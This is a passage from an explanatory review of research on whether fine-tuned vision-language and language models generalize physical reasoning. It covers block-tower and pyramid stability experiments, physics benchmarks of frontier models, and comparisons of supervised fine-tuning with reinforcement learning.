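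The model trained to describe the clips did so correctly 84% of the time but answered only 38% of the counterfactual questions correctly, so most of its errors on those questions probably didn't come from misreading the video. Learning to report what the ball did taught it little about what the ball would do under other conditions.

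## Block towers and supervised fine-tuning

Researchers have studied physical knowledge with block towers for much longer than with simulated pool tables. A simulator can produce any number of towers along with the right answers, and anyone with a few wooden cubes can check whether a model's knowledge extends to real objects. There is also plenty of data on people. Lake and colleagues favour the idea that people run a rough physics simulation in their heads. This idea owes much to a 2013 study by Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, whose simulation model closely matched human judgments about falling blocks.

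### Simulated and real towers in 2016

Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, trained image classifiers to predict whether a tower would fall. They simulated 180,000 stacks of two to four coloured blocks in a game engine, half of them stable, and varied the camera position, background and lighting. They started mostly with networks already trained to classify ordinary photographs, replaced the last layer, and fine-tuned all the weights on the simulated towers.

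To test on real objects, they painted four wooden cubes, stacked them in front of a white bedsheet and steadied the top block with a pole. They lifted the pole and filmed what happened 493 times.

| Network | Simulated towers | Real towers |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, pretrained on photographs | 86.5% | 69.0% |
| GoogLeNet, not pretrained | 86.5% | 59.2% |
| PhysNet, which also predicts where the blocks go | 89.1% | 66.7% |
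| Simple classifier on frozen GoogLeNet features | 65.8% | 62.5% |

Pretraining made no difference on simulated towers but raised accuracy on real ones by almost ten points, so the in-distribution test did not show which network was better. Fine-tuning all the weights, rather than training a simple classifier on frozen features, added about 21 points on simulated towers but fewer than 7 on real ones. PhysNet was also trained to predict which pixels each block would cover up to four seconds later. Predicting this takes some knowledge of how blocks move, but training on it did not improve accuracy on the real towers.

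Part of the drop may come from differences between simulated and real physics rather than from vision. The wooden cubes had small imperfections, and the researchers had not tried to match the simulator's physics to them. PhysNet tended to overestimate the stability of the real towers, as one might expect of a network that had learned the simulator's physics correctly. Ten people who judged the same kinds of picture did clearly worse than PhysNet on simulated towers and about as well on real ones.

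The networks also worked on tower sizes they had not trained on, though less accurately. Leaving four-block towers out of training lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy on simulated four-block towers from 82.3% to 71.3%. Leaving out three-block towers lowered its accuracy on those from 86.7% to 82.0%. Lerer and colleagues concluded that the networks were using local features of the picture and had not just memorized configurations. They also covered parts of the picture with a grey patch to see which parts affected the prediction. In several examples, the unstable joint between two blocks did.

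This is good evidence against memorization, but a shortcut could produce the same results. One such shortcut is the rule that a tower stands if and only if every block has its centre over the block directly below. The rule is exactly right for two blocks, but with three it can wrongly predict either that a tower stands or that it falls, because it ignores the weight of blocks higher up. In the table, the blocks are identical cubes one unit wide, and positions are distances from the centre of the bottom block, whose edge is at 0.5.

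| Centre of middle block | Centre of top block | Centre of mass of the two | Prediction of the rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | Stands | Falls |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Falls | Stands |

In the first tower, no block leans very far over the one below, but the upper two together are too far out. In the second, the top block acts as a counterweight. The predictions of a network that used this rule would depend on the joints between blocks and become less accurate as towers got taller. PhysNet may have learned something better, since in one example its prediction also depended on a block that was holding the others in place.

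Lerer and colleagues report that PhysNet's predictions correlated at 0.69 with people's judgments on real towers and at 0.45 on simulated ones. But a different comparison from the same year found that networks of this kind could judge towers more accurately than people, though their physical understanding was unlike people's, according to *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023).

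### Towers and pyramids

The networks of 2016 could only answer the questions they had trained on. A vision language model accepts any question, so Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could fine-tune it on one question about blocks and then ask another. Their 2025 experiments used the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model. They stored the base model's weights at 4-bit precision to save memory, then trained LoRA adapters in both the part that processes images and the part that produces text. Each run went through 10,000 images ten times, and they averaged the results over three runs.

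All the pictures show coloured blocks in a plain grey room. The tower task uses stacks of two to seven blocks. The researchers made the random shifts between blocks smaller in taller towers, so that about half the towers of each size are stable. The other task, judging whether anything would fall if the red block were removed, uses pyramids of 3, 6, 10 or 15 blocks, and the red block is never at the top.

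The smallest pyramid, two blocks side by side with a third resting on both, shows how closely the two tasks are related. Taking away the red block leaves a two-block tower. Suppose the left block extends from 0 to 1, the right block from 1.1 to 2.1, and the centre of the top block is at 0.9. Without the red block, the top block would fall if the red block was the left one, but nothing would fall if it was the right one. Anyone who can judge whether a two-block tower will stand can answer this if they imagine the scene without the red block.

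The base models were near chance on every size of tower and pyramid. After fine-tuning, the larger model got 61% to 91% right on new pictures with the sizes it had trained on, depending on the task and the number of blocks. Models trained on towers of two to four blocks scored 68% to 83% on new towers of those sizes. People averaged only 63% on towers and 72% on pyramids (next table), with about a hundred participants for each.

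| Picture | Number of blocks | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Towers | 2, 3, 4 | 62%, 71%, 68% |
| Towers | 5, 6, 7 | 65%, 58%, 56% |
| Pyramids | 3, 6, 10, 15 | 68%, 72%, 75%, 76% |

Models trained on towers of two to four blocks were less accurate on taller towers, but remained more accurate than the base model. Models trained on towers of five to seven blocks did no better on those taller towers, so the drop probably has more to do with tall towers being harder, for people as well as for models, than with a failure to transfer. With pyramids, the sizes in the training data made little difference.

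The researchers also tested the models on 100 of the photographs that Lerer and colleagues had taken. The model trained on simulated towers of two to four blocks, the same sizes as the real ones, was above chance only on four-block towers. Some fine-tuned models were below chance on some sizes. These results by size are uncertain. If the sample had the same mix of sizes as the full set, only about 23 photographs showed two-block towers, and with so few, a score can easily be 20 points off by luck.

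A 2016 image classifier got 69% on the full set of photographs, so it is odd that a much larger model, pretrained on far more images, had such trouble with a sample of them. One likely reason is that Lerer and colleagues had about 17 times as many training pictures and deliberately varied the background and lighting, whereas the newer set always used the same grey room. They also fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter. Because fine-tuning on simulated towers had already transferred to real ones to a useful extent, the larger model's failure on photographs doesn't show that such transfer is impossible.

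No model trained on only one of the tasks did well on the other. Models trained only on pyramids did badly even on two-block towers, although the smallest pyramid requires only judging a two-block tower.

The researchers then trained models on 5,000 examples of each task. These models did well on both tasks, with slightly lower accuracy than models trained on only one. They also did somewhat better on the photographs, though not for every size, and their answers agreed more with people's. The preprint's abstract said that fine-tuning does not contribute to robust, human-like generalization. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), the published version, restricts this claim to "task-specific fine-tuning", which fits the results better.

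### Training on people's answers

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had about a hundred people label the 10,000 training pictures of short towers, one person per picture. Only 63.5% of the answers were correct. Surprisingly, a model fine-tuned on these answers was only slightly less accurate on new towers than one fine-tuned on the correct answers, so it was probably more accurate than the people it had learned from. This could happen if people's errors were scattered, because towers that lean a lot would still be labeled "will fall" more often than not, and a network that couldn't predict the individual mistakes would learn that overall tendency.

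The researchers compared models with people using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two observers agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If a model and a person are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same answer on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the pictures, and kappa is 0. If they always agree, kappa is 1.

| Training labels for short towers | Agreement on simulated towers | Agreement on photographs | Agreement on pyramids |
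|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| People's answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

If two observers are each right 70% of the time, a kappa of 0.10 means they agree on 62% of the pictures, and a kappa of 0.31 means they agree on 71%. The model trained on people's answers was also more accurate on the photographs than the one trained on the correct answers.

There are at least two possible explanations. People may judge towers by something like visible lean, which looks much the same in photographs and simulations, and a model trained on their answers may have learned to use the same cue. Or the wrong labels may have helped simply as noise, by making it harder for the model to fit fine details of the simulated images. The greater agreement on simulated towers favours the first explanation, because random noise would not obviously lead a model to share people's errors. A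 good test would be to flip 36.5% of the correct labels at random, train on the resulting labels and see whether accuracy on the photographs still improves.

Either way, the benefit did not extend to pyramids.

### Is a shortcut to blame?

In their 2026 follow-up, which used reinforcement learning, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues called shortcuts a "plausible hypothesis" for the earlier failure. But they did not identify a particular shortcut or test the models on towers where relying on a suspected cue would lead to the wrong answer.

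One possible shortcut is the rule about each block resting on the one below, which would work well on short towers. Another applies to pyramids, where removing a block from the middle of a row is more likely to bring something down than removing one from the end, because a middle block helps to hold up two blocks above it and an end block only one. A model could use this to do better than chance on the larger pyramids without judging balance, but it would not help with towers. These are guesses about what the models might have learned, and several other explanations also fit the results.

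One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned models stopped using the question. Every picture in the tower task came with the same words, so a model could learn the task without using them. Suppose such a model could judge stability perfectly but still answered "will it fall?" when shown a pyramid. The pyramids all stand as drawn, so it would answer "no" every time and be right about half the time, the same as a model that couldn't judge stability at all. A model trained on pyramids might likewise look for a red block to remove when shown a tower.

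The joint training doesn't settle this, because the shape of the stack indicates which question will be asked, so a model could learn two separate rules and still ignore the question. Asking both questions about the same pictures during training would force it to use the question. The share of "yes" answers on the untrained task would also help, since a model that nearly always answers "no" for pyramids may have learned more than its score suggests.

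The models were also small, and the researchers suggest that robust transfer might appear only in larger ones. They did not compare training adapters on a 4-bit model with full fine-tuning. Even an adapter with enough capacity for both tasks could learn a narrow solution when trained on only one. The follow-up also trained adapters, on a newer model of about the same size, so model size and adapter training both remain possible explanations for the lack of robust transfer. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer between visual tasks is generally uneven, and that fine-tuning on one perception task can help with another or interfere with it.

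Perception problems plausibly explain the poor results on photographs, but they are a weaker explanation for the failure to transfer between towers and pyramids, because those pictures share the same blocks, room and style.

So the experiments show that narrow fine-tuning did not give these models knowledge of support that they could use to answer a new question, but they don't show why.

### The strongest models of late 2026

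Qwen2-VL is far behind current models, so its results are weak evidence of what the best VLMs can do. But even the best VLMs don't reliably predict how objects will behave.

The same group had tested larger models without fine-tuning in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2025). According to their later paper, these models did reasonably well at judging towers but poorly at saying whether removing a block would make one fall. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) test nearly the same ability with real objects in *ViSTR-Bench*, a benchmark from July 2026. It includes 117 of their own videos of Jenga towers, and the model must predict whether a tower will stay up after someone removes a block. GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode on was right 67.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 42.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 34.2%. Always giving the more common answer would score 65.0%, and always giving the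 less common one 35.0%, so Claude may have been giving nearly the same answer for every video.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested several of them in November on drawings of chain reactions. In each drawing, someone pushes a ball that sets off a series of ramps, pendulums, seesaws, dominoes and other mechanisms, and the model must say which of the people in the scene will be hit. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one measurement, just enough to change whether one person is hit. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw. It tips the seesaw if the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide but not if it is 1.5. A model that gives a plausible account of the scene without working out the balance will give the same answer to both drawings and be right about that person in only one of them.

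The table gives accuracy on the person whose fate changes, for 124 drawings that all five models answered. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the unaided model got everyone's fate right in both drawings.

| Model | Unaided | With the calculation supplied | Both drawings fully right, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% |
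| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column. On the full set of 854 drawings, the two GPT-6 models reached 75%. Open models with 16 billion parameters or fewer stayed near chance, even with the calculation written out. Models of the size that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues fine-tuned are thus much worse at using a physical calculation than the largest models.

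Ferrara also replaced the picture with the exact coordinates of every object, much as Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had suggested for blocks. Three Claude models improved only from 57–59% to 60–64%, so misreading the picture was not their main problem. But these were flat drawings on a visible grid, and perception may matter much more in three-dimensional scenes. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people did better than the best open models on 9 of 13 tasks. On the volume task, they led both the best open and the best frontier models by at least 37 percentage points.

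The models' main failure in *DominoBench* was in identifying and calculating the quantity that decides the outcome. Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Context Builders*, likewise trace VLMs' weakness in physical reasoning to an inability to turn what they have learned into predictions. The calculation Ferrara supplied also included some facts that a still picture can't show, such as a ball's speed when it reaches a ledge, so part of the improvement came from extra information.

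Ferrara did not test people, and they might not do much better. Every pair sits close to a tipping point, where a rough mental simulation is least reliable, and people score only 63% even on ordinary block towers. The gap between people and models is much clearer on questions that need no calculation. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 112 VLMs on conservation, the principle that some changes in appearance leave a quantity the same. People scored 98.35%, while the paper concludes that the models cannot reason about such changes.

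A model can also match people's accuracy while predicting in a different way. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared how well people and V-JEPA2, a model trained on video, predict physical events. The model was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%, but the model's answers differed from people's on 26.4% of the items, while people differed from one another on 4.8%. Models did worse than people on dominoes, where one event leads to the next, and better on judging whether objects were linked. The researchers think the models rely more on statistical regularities in the scenes than on simulating what happens next.

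None of these tests involved fine-tuning a frontier model on towers and then asking it about pyramids. Such a model would start out much more capable than Qwen2-VL. If it can already carry out the right calculation when given it, fine-tuning might only need to teach it to do so unprompted, which is a much smaller change than learning about support from 10,000 pictures.

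## Whether reinforcement learning generalizes better

The tower models in the last section were trained with SFT. RL has a reputation for generalizing better, and much of that reputation comes from one paper.

### Cards and street corners

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, fine-tuned the vision-language model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. The prompt always states the current rule.

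Suppose the cards are a queen, a 4, a 3 and an ace. Under the training rule, the queen is worth 10, and one answer is (10 − 4) × (3 + 1) = 24. Under the new rule, the queen is worth 12, and one answer is (12 − 4) × 3 × 1 = 24. The arithmetic is no harder, but a model that keeps using 10 despite the prompt will get it wrong.

The other task is to follow written directions through real city streets. In training, the model turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it has to use relative directions, such as "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

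Chu and colleagues started every model with some SFT, then gave one copy more SFT and another copy RL, with equal amounts of computation. The table gives accuracy under the new rules, measured as the share of games solved for the cards and the share of correct steps for navigation.

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
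| Navigation with text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The study also kept the rules the same and changed what the model saw. After training on black cards, accuracy on red ones rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on routes in New York, success in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

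On all six tests, RL improved performance and SFT reduced it, but the gains from RL varied a lot in size. Under the new card rule, RL added only about three points, and the model still failed at least 85% of the games.

Part of that gain depended on feedback. A program checked each answer, and the model could see its earlier attempts when it tried again. RL improved accuracy under the new card rule by 0.48 points with one check per game and by 5.99 points with ten. A model that has learned to correct its mistakes can start with the old rule and still recover, so it may do better without reading the new rule more carefully.

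RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. Without any SFT, Llama's answers were so long and unstructured that the program could not score them, and no RL run improved. When RL started from a model that had been through too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule.

### Moving blocks by trial and error

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested RL on physics tasks in their 2026 follow-up to the tower study. They expected RL to help because many cognitive scientists think children learn how objects behave by acting on them. They fine-tuned adapters for Qwen3-VL-8B with 10,000 images for each of four tasks.

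Two of the tasks use pictures of two to four blocks stacked perfectly except for the top one, which is too far left or right. The model either judges whether the tower is stable or gives a number that moves the top block sideways to the centre. In the other two tasks, the loose block is on the floor beside the tower. The model gives either the sideways move alone or two numbers that move the block sideways and up onto the tower.

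The SFT models trained on the best possible answers, while the RL models generated 16 answers to each picture. A move that produces a stable tower gets a reward of 20 · e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the ideal position, so a perfect move gets 20. On the sideways tasks, a move that leaves the tower unstable gets between −2 and 0, and an answer in the wrong format gets −5.

The table shows each model's score on each task, with the RL score listed before the SFT score. The first row is close to ordinary accuracy, except that an answer in the wrong format counts as −1. The other rows are average scores out of 20.

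| Tested on | Trained to judge stability | Trained to centre the top block | Trained to centre the floor block | Trained to lift the floor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.60 | −0.26 / 0.51 |
| Centring the top block | 10.6 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 0.0 / −0.1 | 0.8 / −0.2 |
| Centring the floor block | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.2 / −0.3 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 5.4 / 19.3 |
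| Lifting the floor block | −0.7 / −0.8 | −0.5 / −0.6 | 3.7 / −5.0 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

Both methods worked well on the tasks they trained on, and RL had no advantage there. Neither transferred reliably to the other tasks.

The most surprising failure is in the second column, where a model that centres the top block almost perfectly scores about zero when the block starts on the floor. In both tasks, the answer is a single number on the same scale: the block's sideways distance from the centre with the sign reversed. The camera and block sizes are the same, and the instructions are nearly the same. The correct answers for the floor block differ only in being larger, because it starts farther away. A model that had learned how distance in the picture corresponds to the number should manage both tasks. This one had learned something narrower, perhaps which small numbers go with which pictures of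 a nearly complete tower. A model trained on the floor block failed in the same way when tested on the top block.

Under the scoring rule, the RL centring model's average of −0.15 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.28 in the units of d, if none of its moves produced a stable tower. By the same calculation, the models that had only learned to judge stability missed by about 0.45. The centring model may therefore have moved the block in the right direction but not far enough. The averages alone can't confirm this, because a few perfect moves among many bad ones could produce the same score.

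Some of the other failures have more to do with format. The RL model that had learned to lift blocks gave invalid answers to 5,770 of the 10,000 stability questions, and 74% of its valid answers were correct. The SFT model that had learned to centre the floor block scored exactly −5 on lifting, which means it never gave the two numbers the task requires.

The strongest evidence for RL is the transfer from centring the top block to judging stability. The text of the final paper gives an accuracy of 0.624 for both methods, but its main table and appendix give 0.788 for RL. The text probably repeats the SFT figure by mistake. If 0.788 is right, RL transferred clearly better here, although the base model was already above chance. But in a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, SFT transferred somewhat and RL did not.

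The scores of 10.6 and 12.2 for models that moved from judging to centring are less impressive than they look, because a model earns most of the 20 points by leaving a block alone when it is already near the centre.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried many changes with an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it almost five times as long, let it reason at length before answering, used smaller adapters and left the image-processing part untouched. None of these changes produced transfer, and the longer training removed the little there had been. RL's one advantage was that a model trained on two tasks in succession could still do the first after learning the second, while the SFT model quickly lost that ability. But even after learning to centre floor blocks and to judge towers with a displaced top block, the RL model could not centre a top block.

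This is arguably a limited kind of interaction, because the model makes one move, gets a score and never sees the tower fall. One version of the lifting task partly addressed this by showing two earlier moves and their results before asking for a final one. Qwen3-VL-8B learned this version too, but could not then do the version with a single picture. Longer sequences in which a model sees the results of its own moves might still work better.

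A second limitation applies to both methods. Every block except the top one is perfectly placed, so a tower in these pictures stands if the top block is off-centre by less than half its width. All four tasks therefore depend mainly on one measurement, and a model could master them without any general idea of support. Because transfer required so little, the failure is more informative than success, which would have been weak evidence that a model had learned a theory of physics.

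### Information the models had but did not use

The linear probes described earlier suggest that the models failed even though they encoded how far the block was from the centre. Besides stability, the probes could decode the top block's displacement from the base model's activations, and this changed little after SFT or RL.

So the information was available before fine-tuning, and the models trained on one task did not use it on the others. But the probes don't show that the models had a concept of stability, since the probes may have needed only a few telltale pixels. The picture also comes before the question in the input, so the activations the probes read cannot depend on the question. A more direct test would be to alter the displacement encoded in the activations and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

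The brief retraining of the older model gives better evidence that something useful carried over from centring to judging stability. The base model needed 25 steps of SFT on stability to reach chance, partly because it first had to learn the answer format. The copies that had learned centring by SFT were above chance after 5 steps. After 100 steps, the base model gave only valid answers but was still less accurate than the others, so learning the format doesn't explain the whole difference.

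SFT prepared the copies better than RL in this experiment. After the extra 100 steps, the copies that had learned centring by SFT scored 78% to 84%, and those that had learned it by RL scored 59% to 75%. The RL copy with the most training on centring did worst. The copies may have carried over only their attention to the position of the top block.

### Ignoring the instructions

In the navigation results from Chu and colleagues, the SFT model's accuracy was 1.3%, far lower than it would get by guessing among a few possible turns. It may have kept answering with compass directions, which would make nearly every step wrong even if it knew the way.

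Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found the same behaviour in a related experiment. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban commands in training were "up", "down", "left" and "right", but some test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none with renamed commands.

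In a "fake" version of the test, the prompt specified the new commands but the program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, which shows that it had learned to play Sokoban but was ignoring the instructions. This shortcut had worked in training because the instructions never varied.

To remedy this, the researchers gave the commands new random names in every training example and included an explanation in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they trained the model on written reasoning instead of answers alone. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

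| Training | Sokoban | Sokoban with numbered commands | Sokoban with a larger grid and two boxes | Cards | Cards with face values of 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
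| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

Varied prompts were enough for the model to handle the renamed commands. They made almost no difference when the face cards took values not used in training, but training on written reasoning raised accuracy on that test from 6% to 86%. With both varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT did better than RL on the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used.

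However, the written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks with RL. The SFT model was therefore imitating strategies that RL had already found. Their RL runs may also have been weak. The run that started from Llama-3.1-8B solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, although it beat the best SFT model on five-card games, 37% to 23%.

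The same distinction between skill and instructions appears in models that call software tools. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports that SFT models lost a lot of accuracy on simple requests when both the format and the content changed, but not when only the content changed.

### How many solutions each method sees

The usual comparison is also flawed because RL often gets more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve question sets from other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language exams. RL raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. During RL the model wrote eight solutions to every problem, while a typical SFT dataset has only one per problem.

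The researchers therefore added more solutions to the SFT data, some from the stronger model Qwen3-14B and others from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained with RL.

| Training on mathematics | Average on the other twelve tests |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, one solution per problem from the stronger model | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution per problem from the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
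| SFT, about 138,000 solutions from the stronger model | 36.7 |
| SFT, about 138,000 solutions from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, about 138,000 solutions, 90% from the RL-trained model | 44.4 |

SFT matched RL when it was trained on as many solutions as RL had produced. Their scores, 44.4 and 43.8, differ by about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, so the result is best read as a tie. They found a similar tie with Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

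About 98,600 of the 138,000 solutions ended in a wrong answer, yet adding these to the 39,600 correct ones improved the scores further, possibly because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. Training several times on a smaller set of solutions, for about the same total amount of training, did not work as well.

Hou and colleagues think that large datasets help because they contain more of the rarely used methods. They had a language model label the methods in the solutions, and it listed 138, many of them rare. When they removed solutions that used rare methods, the fine-tuned model used those methods less often on other tests and solved fewer problems with them.

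They also proved a version of this for a one-layer network trained on problems with several correct solutions. SFT reproduces the solutions roughly as often as they appear in the data, so it learns the rare ones poorly. RL gives every correct solution the same reward and learns them all. If a test problem can be solved only by a rare method, the SFT model is likely to fail. But the proof assumes that RL optimizes over all possible answers at once. In practice, RL samples a few answers at a time and may never try the rare method.

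The results show that much of RL's benefit is in the solutions it produces, which SFT can then pass on to another copy of the model. They don't show that RL can be skipped, because, as in the Sokoban experiment, the best SFT data came from a model already trained with RL.

RL also chooses its data in a less obvious way. In the variant that Hou and colleagues and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used, each answer's weight in training is

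(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If a model answers a question 16 times and 4 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. RL therefore learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection and proposes filtering the data for SFT to get the same benefit.

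### What improved outside mathematics

Three of the twelve tests account for about four fifths of the rise from 33.8 to 43.8, so the rise is weak evidence of a general improvement in reasoning. On one of these tests, MMLU-Pro, RL raised the score from 9.2% to 45.7%. The questions have ten options, so guessing would give 10%. The model trained on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. A lack of knowledge can't explain a score so far below guessing, so that model must usually have failed to give an answer that the grading program recognized. Some of RL's gain probably comes from giving recognizable answers more often.

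Training on mathematics did not improve the models' everyday physical knowledge, as measured by PIQA, one of the twelve tests. The RL model scored 76.1%, slightly below the base model's 77.1%, and SFT on one solution per problem made no real difference either.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got broader improvements from SFT alone. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved in mathematics but improved little or got worse elsewhere, as earlier studies had found. Over eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the base model, an improvement that an experiment stopped early would miss.

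The content of the training data made an enormous difference, even with the same method and the same base model:

| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Solutions with full reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the exploratory reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
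| A number game with full reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

In Countdown, the number game in the last row, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game from Chu and colleagues. SFT on Countdown improved the model's answers to science questions, although the game contains no science. The training must have changed how the model used what it already knew, probably by teaching it to try an approach, check the result and go back if necessary.

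That only works if the model has already learned enough. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on the same mathematics data, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved slightly or got worse on every test. It copied the length of the reasoning without benefiting much. RL has a similar limit, as the causal-graph experiments showed with their smallest model.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT and RL using the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, though the two methods used different amounts of computation.

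The two studies had different results on repetition. Hou and colleagues got better results from training on more distinct solutions than from repeating the same ones, while Ren and colleagues found that eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000. Eight passes through all 20,000 worked better still. The difference may be because the solutions in Ren and colleagues' study were long and came from a stronger model, so one pass may not have been enough to learn from them.

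### Where RL still has an advantage

These results weaken the claim that SFT can only memorize, but RL still often does better. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), RL after SFT improved models' answers to questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. The gains were largest on out-of-domain questions, and most of the improvement came early in RL training.

RL has also done well with models that control robots. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced an earlier comparison in which RL policies succeeded 94% of the time in distribution and about 75% out of distribution, compared with 78% and about 55% for SFT policies. Both kinds of policy therefore lost around 20 points when conditions changed, and most of RL's lead was already present in distribution. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, RL did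 better than SFT in one such study when the meaning of the task or the way of carrying it out changed, but about the same when only the appearance changed. By contrast, RL had a large advantage with the red cards and unfamiliar cities.

### Method, data and prior ability

Together, the experiments suggest that the choice between SFT and RL matters less than what the model trains on and what it could already do. RL has a practical advantage because it generates many solutions at the model's own level and keeps adjusting them. SFT can get much of the same benefit from varied instructions and enough good solutions. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2026) also cites several studies in which models generalized poorly after SFT without written reasoning.

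The reasoning gains are also a different kind of generalization from the one the block tasks test. A model that improves at science after training on mathematics is drawing on science it learned in pretraining. The block models had to apply one measurement to a new task, and neither method taught them to do that reliably.

The block experiments used the kind of data that produced poor generalization elsewhere. Each model trained on one task, with one prompt and mostly without written reasoning. The fixed wording is unlikely to be the main cause, because rewording the questions made little difference to the fine-tuned models. The lack of variety in the tasks is a more likely cause. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues let one model reason before answering, but they trained it only to centre the top block. Both methods would have a much better chance of generalizing if the models trained on many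 kinds of physical task, with worked reasoning, and were tested on a new one.

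## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

The block models had to interpret pictures and trained on only 10,000 of them, so poor perception or a lack of data could explain some of their failures. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on far more data in a simpler form, the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions looked nothing like the law of gravity.

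### What Newton added to Kepler

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who has recorded enough of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and use it to predict where the planet will go next.

Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force. A planet and a star with masses m₁ and m₂, separated by a distance r, attract each other with a force

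F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration. One can therefore predict an orbit by working out the pull, adjusting the planet's velocity, moving it a short way and repeating.

Kepler's and Newton's methods give the same predictions for orbits alone, but Newton's laws also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets, as Vafa (2025) points out in a summary of the research. If a spacecraft in orbit fires its engine for a minute, its ellipse changes, and Kepler's description offers no way to work out the new one. With Newton's laws, one can calculate the new orbit by adding the engine's thrust to gravity.

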